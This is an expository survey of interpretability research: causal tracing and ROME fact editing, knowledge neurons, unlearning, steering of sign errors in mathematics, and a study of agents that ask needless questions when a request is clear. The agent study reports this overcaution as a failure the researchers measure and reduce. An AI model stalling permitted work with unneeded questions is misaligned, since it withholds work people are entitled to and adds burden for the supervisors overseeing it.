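A change to the training loss had a much clearer effect. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ordinary architecture to predict only the answer, attention on the first token fell to 4.9%, with little variation between runs. The models found the hidden value about as often as before, though neither version did much better than picking one of the values in the text at random. This fits the sum-to-one account, because most positions no longer had to produce a useful output, so there was less need to suppress the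 heads' output there. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective produces the sink, not the architecture. Their experiment shows that the objective matters, but the Qwen team removed most of a sink by changing only the architecture, so a sink seems to require both.

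## Editing stored facts where tracing says they lie

The teams that removed attention sinks trained new networks, but researchers can also test an explanation by editing the weights of a network that is already trained. In the best-known attempt, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues argued that language models store facts in their middle MLP layers. They changed individual facts by rewriting one of those layers, and took their success as confirmation that the facts were stored there. Researchers later found that such edits work about as well in layers where the paper's tracing method finds little sign of the fact.

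### Three runs of one sentence

To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
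3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a clean activation at one token and one layer, then let the model compute the rest.

The importance of that activation is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to almost zero, and restoring one activation raises it to 40%. That activation must carry much of what the model needs to answer.

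Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token (the "le" of "Needle") in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence, just before the answer.

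To explain this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers receive a vector representing the subject and add stored properties of that subject to the residual stream. They proposed that attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Writing "Paris" into one layer

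The second matrix of an MLP layer, W, turns the activations of the layer's neurons into its output. Meng and colleagues treated W as a memory. The neuron activations for a subject are a key k, and the output Wk is the value that the layer recalls. (These keys and values have nothing to do with those of attention.) Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, gives one key k* a new value v*:

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

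Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C describes how keys vary in text from Wikipedia, and it keeps the disturbance to other memories small. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes k* by averaging the neuron activations at "le" over 50 texts, each with a short random opening before the name.
2. It finds v* by gradient descent, searching for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
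3. It puts k* and v* into the formula. Multiplying the new W by k* now gives exactly v*.

The edit moves the output for every key in the same direction, Λ, by an amount that depends on how closely the key resembles k*. If C weighted all directions equally, a key of the same length as k*, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, would receive 60% of the change. The output for another Seattle landmark with a similar key might therefore shift partway toward Paris.

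Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they built for the purpose. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, how often it did so when they rephrased the prompt, and how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects.

| Method | New answer | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects unharmed |
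|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

### Why the success looked like confirmation

ROME beat the baselines, but the evidence about location came from running it at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and success on rephrased prompts peaked around layer 18, among the middle layers where tracing effects were strong. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

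This seems to meet most of the conditions for a good engineering test. The edit followed from the explanation, and edits at other places served as controls. But the comparison used averages over many facts, and middle layers could be easier to edit for reasons unrelated to storage, such as having plenty of later layers to act on the edit. A sharper test would compare individual facts. If location matters, editing layer 6 should work better for a fact that tracing places there than for one that tracing places in layer 18.

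### Tracing effects and edit success, fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), made this comparison with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For many facts the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where MEMIT makes its edits. The researchers applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers and measured success by

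rewrite score = (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. In most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

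These figures need some care because ROME almost always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. The poor results in the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. Even so, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured success on paraphrases or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset or another localization method.

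The high success rate also makes a successful edit weak evidence for the claim about location. If edits succeed 99% of the time where a fact is stored and 96% of the time elsewhere, one success raises belief in the location only from 50% to 51%.

### Four attempts to rescue the link

Inserting a false fact differs from tracing, which restores a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some closer to tracing, to see whether the link would reappear.

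| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Normal | Make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the corrupted run's answer more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make the true answer more likely |

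They made these edits with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one layer or five. In the four new problems, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Yet adding the tracing effect never raised the explained variance by more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, a problem of little practical use. Tracing was almost no help in finding the best layer even for erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location should help most.

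### How an edit can override a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. In an invented example, layers 16 to 20 together raise the logit of "Seattle" by 8 relative to "Paris". An edit in layer 6 ultimately raises the logit of "Paris" by 12. "Paris" now has the higher logit by 4, although the later layers still supply "Seattle".

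ROME's search for v* makes such an override likely. Gradient descent searches for any output at the chosen layer that makes the model answer "Paris". Finding one shows that the layer can influence the answer, but the old fact may have come from elsewhere in the model.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), in which Makelov and colleagues described dormant pathways, makes this objection more formally. It shows that a rank-one weight edit is approximately equivalent to changing the activations along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues expect such edits to exist in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating a feature, whether or not the layer recalls the fact. In tests on facts, they found directions in MLP layers that strongly pushed the model towards a false answer but worked through dormant pathways.

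Hase and colleagues also argue that finding where activations carry information about a fact during a run, which is what tracing is used for, is a different problem from choosing the best weights to edit. Tracing could therefore locate the information correctly without helping to choose the weights. They still credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The edits thus support the claim about the token more than the claim about the layer.

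If any middle layer could hold any fact, as conjectured, it is less surprising that edits succeed in many layers. But then a successful edit cannot show which layer held a particular fact. Researchers disagree about whether layers are so interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a study in which reordering a transformer's layers made little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite one in which swapping layers greatly damaged performance.

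### The best possible edit at a random place

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how much even an ideal edit could show about location. They started from a published method for making a language model more truthful, which uses probes to find the attention heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. The method then steers the model by adding to each of these heads its average activation for true answers minus its average for false ones.

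In Alpaca-7B, the method picked 16 of the 1,024 heads. Wang and Veitch compared them with 16 random sets of the same size, using questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They scored the answers on truthfulness and informativeness. The chosen heads did much better than the random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard for a matched control, this was strong evidence that the chosen heads were special.

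The control was weaker than it looked because the same activations determined both which heads to steer and which direction to add. At a head where true and false answers produce similar activations, the computed direction may be mostly noise, so steering there could fail even if a better direction existed.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find at each place. They fine-tuned the model to prefer true answers, but let the change act only through selected heads. Using the 16 heads that the probes had chosen worked about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but so, often, did using 16 random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched the full fine-tuning, though none of the five had scored well on the probe.

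They conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that its location encodes the behaviour. The experiment supports this well for optimized edits. An edit trained on thousands of pairs of answers can supply the information itself, so it may succeed wherever the head's output can affect the rest of the network. ROME's v* is also optimized, which may be why it works in so many layers.

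The original steering method searches much less, so its better results at the chosen heads are harder to dismiss. They suggest that simple averages separate true from false answers better at those heads, but they don't show that the model relies on those heads when it answers.

### Knowledge neurons and grammar neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed a narrower location for facts. Under their knowledge neuron thesis, a fact depends on a handful of MLP neurons. They scored each neuron by how strongly changes in its activation affected the probability of the right answer. When they set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, that probability fell.

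In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, but it also reduced the likelihood of "scattered", which can describe singular nouns but appears more often with plural ones. The neuron seems to respond to which words occur together as well as to the grammatical rule.

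These interventions shifted probabilities but rarely changed the model's answer. In the grammar tests that Niu and colleagues highlight, at most 5.2% of answers flipped. For facts, they cite another team's evaluation in which neuron edits produced the desired answer 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The neurons clearly contribute to the answer, but the rest of the network usually determines it.

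They also questioned the two-stage account behind ROME. Traces of grammatical sentences did not show the division between early MLP layers and late attention, and neither did many traces of facts. ROME's edits also failed to carry over to reversed or reworded prompts. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that changed its answer for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still answered with a dentist for "tooth pain".

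The failure on reversed sentences is weak evidence against Meng and colleagues, who had said that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Their account predicts it, because a sentence that starts with "Rome" doesn't contain the key for "Canada". The failure does challenge the description of the stored association as knowledge, because a person who knows that Rome is the capital of Canada also knows which country's capital Rome is. Niu and colleagues prefer to say that MLP layers store "token expression patterns".

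They agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but reject the broader suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help control it. They think the explanations so far have been too simple and that researchers need to study whole circuits, including attention.

### Aiming at the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested an edit based on a more detailed account of fact recall, in which some MLP layers look up facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream, and later components extract the one needed to answer the question. Causal tracing measures effects on the output, so it may be biased towards the extraction components. Editing these could block one way of asking for a fact while leaving the fact available. Changing the lookup should stop the old fact from entering the residual stream, however someone asks for it.

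The main test used athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's output, and treated the layers where accuracy rose quickly as the lookup layers. For facts with more possible answers, they first found the components that directly affected the answer, then the MLP layers that fed into those components.

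They then fine-tuned the selected components to give 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and ordinary language. For comparison, they made the same edit to components chosen by causal tracing, random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters.

After training the models on ordinary sentences, Guo and colleagues asked them about the athletes in multiple-choice form. The models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the places tracing identified recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models with edited lookup layers.

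Probes gave a similar result. After edits guided by tracing, the old sport was still readable in early layers almost perfectly, whereas after edits to the lookup layers, the probes detected the old sport less often and the new one earlier. This evidence is less independent for the sports data, because the researchers had used probes to choose the layers.

This is a better test of location than ROME's success. The account predicts that the edit will carry over to new kinds of question, and random MLP layers trained by the same method provide a control. If the chosen layers had no special role, they would be unlikely to beat that control. However, a change in earlier layers could also have an advantage because it can affect more of the later computation, whatever those layers do. Editing the MLP layers just before the lookup would test this alternative.

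The advantage also depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues changed the stored facts to make every player of one sport a golfer, most choices of which components to edit worked about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the smaller groups of athletes, because in the other tasks the facts were either too easy or too hard to recover.

Guo and colleagues confirmed that edits guided by tracing often do no better than training the whole model, as the results of Hase and colleagues suggest. But they reject the conclusion that localization is useless for editing. Hase and colleagues tested whether the model gave the desired answer to the original prompt or a paraphrase. An edit can pass that test by overriding the old fact without removing it, but such an edit is more likely to fail when the question takes a new form or someone retrains the model.

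### Consequences that do not follow

Changing a fact should also change the answers to questions that depend on it. For example, if the Space Needle is in Paris, it is in France. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) tested GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B on 120 edits to facts about well-known subjects. ROME changed the edited fact itself in 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 99% in Llama 2. On two tests that combined the edited fact with another, it scored 22% and 0% in GPT-2 XL, and 20% and 4% in Llama 2.

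Cao and colleagues then compared each component's contribution to the answer before and after successful edits. With ROME, MEMIT and two other methods, the new answer gained most of its support from attention in the middle and late layers. An edit to an MLP layer could produce this result, because later attention heads may copy the edited layer's output.

They used this finding to design a steering method, MEGA, that acts on attention and the residual stream in those layers. On CounterFact, it gave the new answer to paraphrased questions 93% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Llama 2. An earlier method that steers only the last layer reached 85% and 83%. On the facts about well-known subjects, MEGA's average score matched the earlier method's in GPT-2 XL and was below ROME's in Llama 2.

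MEGA's success supports the analysis only modestly, because its best settings covered wide ranges of layers, such as 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48, and the best range varied with the dataset. Steering only the MLP outputs brought limited gains, which is better evidence that attention matters.

Edits also disturb facts that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The 62.5% figure is much higher than the scores on combined facts above, but the two studies used different models and sets of questions.

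Disturbance was more common when the edited fact's key was close to the keys of the facts to preserve, as one would expect from ROME's formula. Huang and colleagues treat this as a correlation because they did not vary the distances. As a remedy, they plan the new values for a group of related facts together and reject edits that look unlikely to work. This improved their measures of both problems by at least 7%.

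### Damage from thousands of edits

Errors accumulate when edits are made one at a time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 10,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. With both MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, the edits stopped working reliably after about 2,000, and the model also became much worse at an ordinary language task. Making all 10,000 edits together did not cause this collapse.

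Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the weights. MEMIT protects the model's original memories but not earlier edits, so in the worst case its changes to the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that also protect earlier edits can slow this growth to logarithmic. Liu and colleagues derive an update that gives the same weights after each step as making all the edits so far at once, at least when each layer has its own fixed targets. Under their assumptions, the total change stays below a fixed limit.

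With this update, Qwen3-8B gave the desired answer for 91.3% of its CounterFact edits after 10,000 steps. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after 1,000 steps. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0% of paraphrased questions and kept its original answer on 8.8% of the prompts that the edits should not have affected. The last figure was already down to 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so preventing collapse did not make the edits precise.

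The new update follows from describing an MLP matrix as a memory that links keys to values, and this description is useful because the update is stable. But the algebra holds for any matrix, including one in a layer that never stored the original facts.

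## Wrong signs and needless questions, each tested in five model families

Most of the studies of stored facts tested only one to three models, which makes it hard to tell whether an edit failed because the location was wrong or because of something peculiar to that model. Two studies from late 2026 each applied one procedure to five model families, with the criteria for success written down before the results were seen. One tried to change wrong plus and minus signs in mathematics, and the other to stop agents from asking needless questions.

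### One wrong sign in a long calculation

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies errors in which a model gets one sign wrong and everything else right. For one 4 × 4 determinant, the correct sum was 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83. Qwen-2.5-72B put a minus instead of a plus in front of the third term, which turned −120 into +120, and answered 323. The second task was integration by parts, where each use of the rule ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du introduces a minus that a model can misplace.

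The researchers collected such errors, along with correctly written signs, from five models, which gave ten combinations of model and task. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers, directions and success criteria, and held back another 2,253 for testing.

To find the layer where a model settles on a sign, they replayed its own solution up to the token before the sign. They then used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream at every layer as if the network ended there. The written sign's lead at each layer is its logit minus the other sign's logit. Depending on the model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70–100% of errors, excluding cases with a weak final lead. It usually peaked there for correct signs too, so the late peak is not specific to errors.

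### Layers that stamp and layers that amplify

Agarwal and colleagues next measured how much each MLP layer's output adds directly to the lead. In most of the models, a few late layers contributed most. Such a layer could be a stamp, which pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model is about to write, or an amplifier, which strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. Both push towards minus when the model writes a minus, so they differ only when it writes a plus. The table shows the average push towards the written sign on determinant errors, in logits.

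| Layer | Model wrote a plus | Model wrote a minus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | −0.72 | +1.74 |
| Gemma, layer 58 | −0.98 | +2.18 |
| Llama, layer 79 | +2.99 | +1.13 |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +1.56 | +0.97 |
| Mistral, layer 39 | −0.14 | +0.18 |

On these errors, the layers in Qwen and Gemma acted as stamps and those in Llama and Phi-4 as amplifiers, while Mistral's had little effect of either kind. None of the chosen layers always pushed towards plus. This may be because mathematical text marks negative results with a minus but usually leaves positive ones unmarked. One of Qwen's stamps was present before the model was trained to follow instructions, which fits this explanation, but nobody has yet checked the explanation against the training text.

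### Subtracting the minus direction

The engineering test was to subtract a single direction from the output of two late layers in each model. The direction d is the output matrix's row for "−" minus its row for "+", after a small rescaling. If d̂ is d shortened to length 1 and h is a layer's output, the change is

h ← h − α (h · d̂) d̂

A dose of α = 1 removes the layer's output along this direction. A dose of α = 3 reverses and doubles it, so an output of 2 becomes −4. The table shows how many of the held-out errors where the model wrote a minus flipped to a plus at α = 3.

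| Model | Determinants | Integration by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4 | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

Llama's 93% comes from 14 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 99%. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 errors across the discovery and held-out cases combined.

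The change removes minus signs whether or not they are mistakes. In Llama, it also flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants. Copying average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones corrected almost none of them, because the chosen layers seem to hold nothing specific to errors. The explanation therefore accounts for how a model writes a sign but not for why it writes the wrong one.

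The distinction between stamps and amplifiers led to the more specific prediction that reversing a stamp would strengthen a written plus and reversing an amplifier would weaken it. On determinant errors with a written plus, the plus sign's lead grew by 2.4 logits in Qwen and 1.6 in Gemma, but fell by 8.5 in Llama.

### What a push near the output tests

All these effects are close to what the readouts already implied. Contributions to the logits add up, so if two layers contribute c₁ and c₂ to a lead of M, the lead after the subtraction should be roughly

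M − α (c₁ + c₂)

On held-out determinants, Phi-4's two layers contributed 1.67 and 1.16 logits on average. Three times their sum is 8.5 logits, and the measured fall was 8.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 8.4, and the measured fall was 7.2. The test therefore confirms that later parts of the network don't undo the change, but it adds little to the evidence about which layers matter.

The controls also don't show whether the choice of layers matters. A random direction barely affects the difference between two particular logits, so that control was bound to fail. Subtracting the sign direction at middle layers also did nothing, because the size of the change depends on how much a layer writes along that direction, and those layers wrote little. A better control would add an equally strong push towards plus at late layers outside the chosen set. If it flipped as many signs, the choice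 of layers would not matter.

*Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, a researcher's project page, gives an extreme example from five-digit addition. A probe at layer 4 of a Qwen2.5 model perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, but steering along the probe's direction flipped at most 9.8% of cases. Pushing the last layer along the output direction for the correct digit flipped 100%, but this would work regardless of how the model adds, and it requires knowing the answer in advance.

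### Why the subtraction failed on Phi-4

Phi-4's median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits in the discovery cases, while the other models' medians were between about 0.5 and 7.5. By the formula above, a dose of 3 flips a lead of 17.8 only if the two layers together contribute at least 5.9 logits, and they contributed 2.8. The MLP layers' total push towards the written sign was spread over about 15 late layers, and these two supplied only 19% of it. On integration by parts, most of the leads were between 28 and 32 logits.

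Phi-4 was the least localized of the five models, judged by the number of layers needed to account for most of the lead. Agarwal and colleagues call it the best-localized because its leads peaked in the last quarter of its layers most consistently, in 97% and 100% of errors on the two tasks. But that quarter contains ten layers, and many of them can contribute to a late peak. The lead and each layer's contribution can both be measured in an ordinary run, and together they were enough to predict this failure, although the researchers write that only an intervention can measure margin and redundancy.

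Other results are harder to explain. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 15 layers with their averages, the lead on determinant errors fell by only 1.3 logits. If those layers write the sign, the lead should have fallen much further. One possible reason is that Phi-4 wrote a minus in most of these cases, so the average output may also push towards minus. Mean ablation would then leave much of the push in place. On held-out determinants, ablating five identified layers lowered the lead by 0.2 logits, while ablating five random ones lowered it by 2.7, which also fits the explanation poorly.

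Stronger doses did flip errors, at least in the discovery cases. At α = 12, subtracting the direction at layer 37 alone flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and at layer 39 alone it flipped 29 of 40 errors in integration by parts. Random directions flipped none. The researchers also gave each of 16 cases its own dose, calculated from how it had responded before, and flipped seven. They aimed to bring the lead exactly to zero, so even small errors in the estimate would leave about half the cases unflipped. A somewhat larger dose would have tested the margin explanation better.

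### What the 29 checks add

Agarwal and colleagues committed six predictions per model, with numerical criteria, to a public code repository before running that model's held-out cases. They had dropped one criterion before any measurement, leaving 29 checks, of which 23 passed. Four of the six failures were near-misses on Gemma. They had fixed layers 55 and 58 for Gemma's tests, but its strongest layers turned out to be 58 and 60, which they used for the steering results in the table above. At the layers fixed in advance, the subtraction flipped 27% of eligible determinant errors.

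Not every preregistered check was a sharp test of the explanation. Several tested whether a pattern from the discovery cases, such as leads that peak late, would recur in new ones, which would probably happen whatever the late layers do. The steering check on Llama's determinants was exploratory and required no minimum number of flips.

The researchers predicted that steering would fail for Phi-4. They probably based this on Phi-4's discovery cases, where steering flipped 1 of 51 determinant errors. They can't have based it on the location of the layers, which was the same in the other models. The researchers suggest that stamps are easier to overturn than amplifiers, but Llama's amplifiers gave the highest success rate.

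Another preregistered study, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), looked at which rules survive a language model's training. If the intervention itself hadn't worked properly, the study counted the check as neither a pass nor a failure. In its attempts to rescue a rule, three predictions passed, three failed, and two counted as neither.

### An agent that asks when the request is clear

In the other study, *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave an agent a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. The agent had to either act on one item or ask a question. They paired each request with two lists, one that made it clear and one that made it ambiguous. Most of the models asked a question in 84–90% of the clear cases, and Phi-4 asked in 36%. Only five of 13 candidate families were suitable, because the method needs models that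 sometimes ask and sometimes act when the request is clear.

The researchers trained a probe on the activations just before the reply to predict whether the model would ask a question, then steered along the probe's direction. Suppose activations along this direction average 4 when a model asks and 1 when it acts. The milder change sets the value to 1, and the stronger one sets it to −2, which is as far below 1 as 4 is above it. The researchers chose the layer and the dose on training cases, then tested those choices once on new cases.

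| Model | Layer steered | Needless questions stopped, milder change | Stronger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 of 26 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 75% | 100% |

At these layers, random directions stopped no questions, but the researchers tried them only with the milder recipe, so the fair comparison is with the 12–75% in the third column. Even that comparison is a weak test, because asking and acting cases have almost the same average along a random direction, and the recipe therefore barely changes the activation.

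A more demanding control used the direction that separates a prompt telling the model always to ask from one telling it never to ask. With the milder change, this direction stopped 5 of 74 questions in Qwen, while the probe's direction stopped 15. In Gemma it stopped all 76, while the probe's direction stopped 9. The layer may be right for Gemma, but the probe did not find the most effective direction in it.

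Under the stronger change, Qwen acted on the correct item in 95% of its full replies. The steering supplied no information about which item was correct, so the model must already have identified it.

### Changing the belief about ambiguity

A model might ask needlessly because it wrongly represents the request as ambiguous. Zavattari and colleagues tested this by training a second probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous. In four families, the probe gave a clear "unambiguous" reading even when the model went on to ask. Changing the activations along this second direction also had almost no effect on whether the model asked. Shifting them toward "unambiguous" stopped at most 1 of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma, and shifting them toward "ambiguous" produced one new question in 25 attempts across both models.

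The researchers describe this "belief" as causally inert in all four families, but they report changing it in only these two. Even in these two, the model might use a different representation of ambiguity from the one the probe reads. These models also asked about most clear requests, so their behaviour already depended little on ambiguity. Phi-4 would be a better subject, because the probe's reading was much closer to "ambiguous" when the model asked than when it acted, but the researchers don't report changing the "belief" there.

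They combined the two probes in a practical method that steers the model only when the probes indicate that the request is clear and the model is about to ask a question. In three runs on Qwen with 200 new requests each, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the model asked only two to four fewer legitimate questions. The baseline, a prompt telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions, made the problem slightly worse. The method is useful, but its success doesn't depend on the belief being inert.

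### Training only the located layers

The researchers then tried to make the correction permanent with LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains small added matrices. One version trained only a band of layers around the place where steering worked, and the other trained all layers on the same data. To pass, a run had to at least halve both a simulated supervisor's interventions and the supervisor's total burden, which includes time spent watching. It also had to lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and keep the model's general abilities. The table shows how many runs passed.

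| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, training every layer made the model stop asking 11 to 14 legitimate questions, while training only eight of its 36 layers did not. In Gemma, the version with only a narrow band of layers trained never asked a question, even when every request was ambiguous. With three layers trained, Gemma could not learn the correction. With 8 to 12, it learned to stop asking altogether, and with 18 of its 26, it learned to stop only when the request was clear. Gemma's failure therefore seems to come from the band's narrowness, not from its position.

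The same concern applies to Qwen's success. Training eight layers might have worked because it changed fewer weights, regardless of which layers they were. The matched control would train eight other layers, away from where steering worked, but Zavattari and colleagues report no such run.

### Two rules for predicting the outcome

After the first two models, the researchers predicted that restricted training would pass in models where the probe's direction had a low cosine similarity to the direction from the "always ask" and "never ask" prompts. The similarity was 0.12 in Qwen, meaning the two directions were almost unrelated, and 0.52 in Gemma. OLMo-3 had the lowest similarity of all, 0.07, but restricted training failed in all three runs.

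Steering had worked best near the middle of OLMo-3, so a revised rule predicted that restricted training in middle layers would make a model lose too many legitimate questions. Both rules correctly predicted failure for Mistral-Nemo. For Phi-4, the first rule predicted that restricted training would pass, while the revised rule predicted that the model would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run, Phi-4 lost nine, which was within the limit, but the supervisor's burden fell by only 28%, too little to pass. Both rules were therefore wrong, and the researchers chose not to fit a third to the same five models.

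The later runs make this verdict on the revised rule less certain. In the second run, Phi-4 lost 11 legitimate questions, as the revised rule had predicted. In the third, it met every criterion, as the first rule had predicted. The first rule had already failed on OLMo-3, but the case against the revised rule depends partly on whether Phi-4 lost nine questions or 11. The researchers recorded these predictions in their own notes and decline to call them preregistered because nobody outside the team could check the dates.

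### Refuted or incomplete

Someone who edits a located layer usually assumes both that the location is right and that nothing else in the network will outweigh the change. The failure on Phi-4 shows that the second assumption is false for the two layers the researchers steered. It doesn't refute the claim that those layers push towards the written sign, since the lead fell by about as much as their contributions implied. The claim that they matter more than other layers is more doubtful, because ablating random layers had a larger effect.

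Almost any failed edit could be attributed to unknown backup components, so adding redundancy to an explanation after a failure can be just an excuse. The addition improves the explanation if it predicts something new, such as the dose at which signs will flip. For Phi-4, the simple sum of contributions gets the effect of a moderate dose about right. At high doses, the subtraction lowered the lead by only half to two thirds as much as the effect at α = 1 implied, so the simple sum is still an incomplete account.

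Researchers may be able to predict some of this opposition before they edit anything. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied self-repair in four models that judged whether statements were true. They argue that the parts that seem to step in after an ablation were already working against the removed part. They describe a part's contribution to the answer as

contribution = own + γλ

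Here λ is 1 when the main signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If a part's own contribution is 1 and γ is −3, it contributes −2 normally, 1 after an ablation and 4 after a reversal, without anything having to switch on. Of 81 parts downstream of the main signal, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The alignment between a part's weights and the signal predicted the size of γ fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. An explanation could therefore include a rough forecast of how strongly a part will oppose the signal, though the evidence comes mostly from one task.

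A model can also update a representation redundantly, even when the representation is compact. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a model that tracked its position in two mathematical structures, using only one or two directions for each. In one structure, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect of editing the position. In the other, cutting any single component removed at most 24%, and cutting four connections together removed 69%. But failing to find a single important component does not prove that the computation is distributed. As *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) points out, it rules out only the interventions that the researchers tried.

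Training the located layers relies on another assumption, that the place where a model makes a decision is also a good place to teach it a better one. Hase and colleagues had found no such link for stored facts. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) found that, for errors caused by small changes to a prompt, adding trainable parts did the most damage in the layers flagged as responsible. So when restricted training fails in OLMo-3 or Mistral-Nemo, the failure is weak evidence against the claim that the decision passes through those layers. The steering results support that claim directly.

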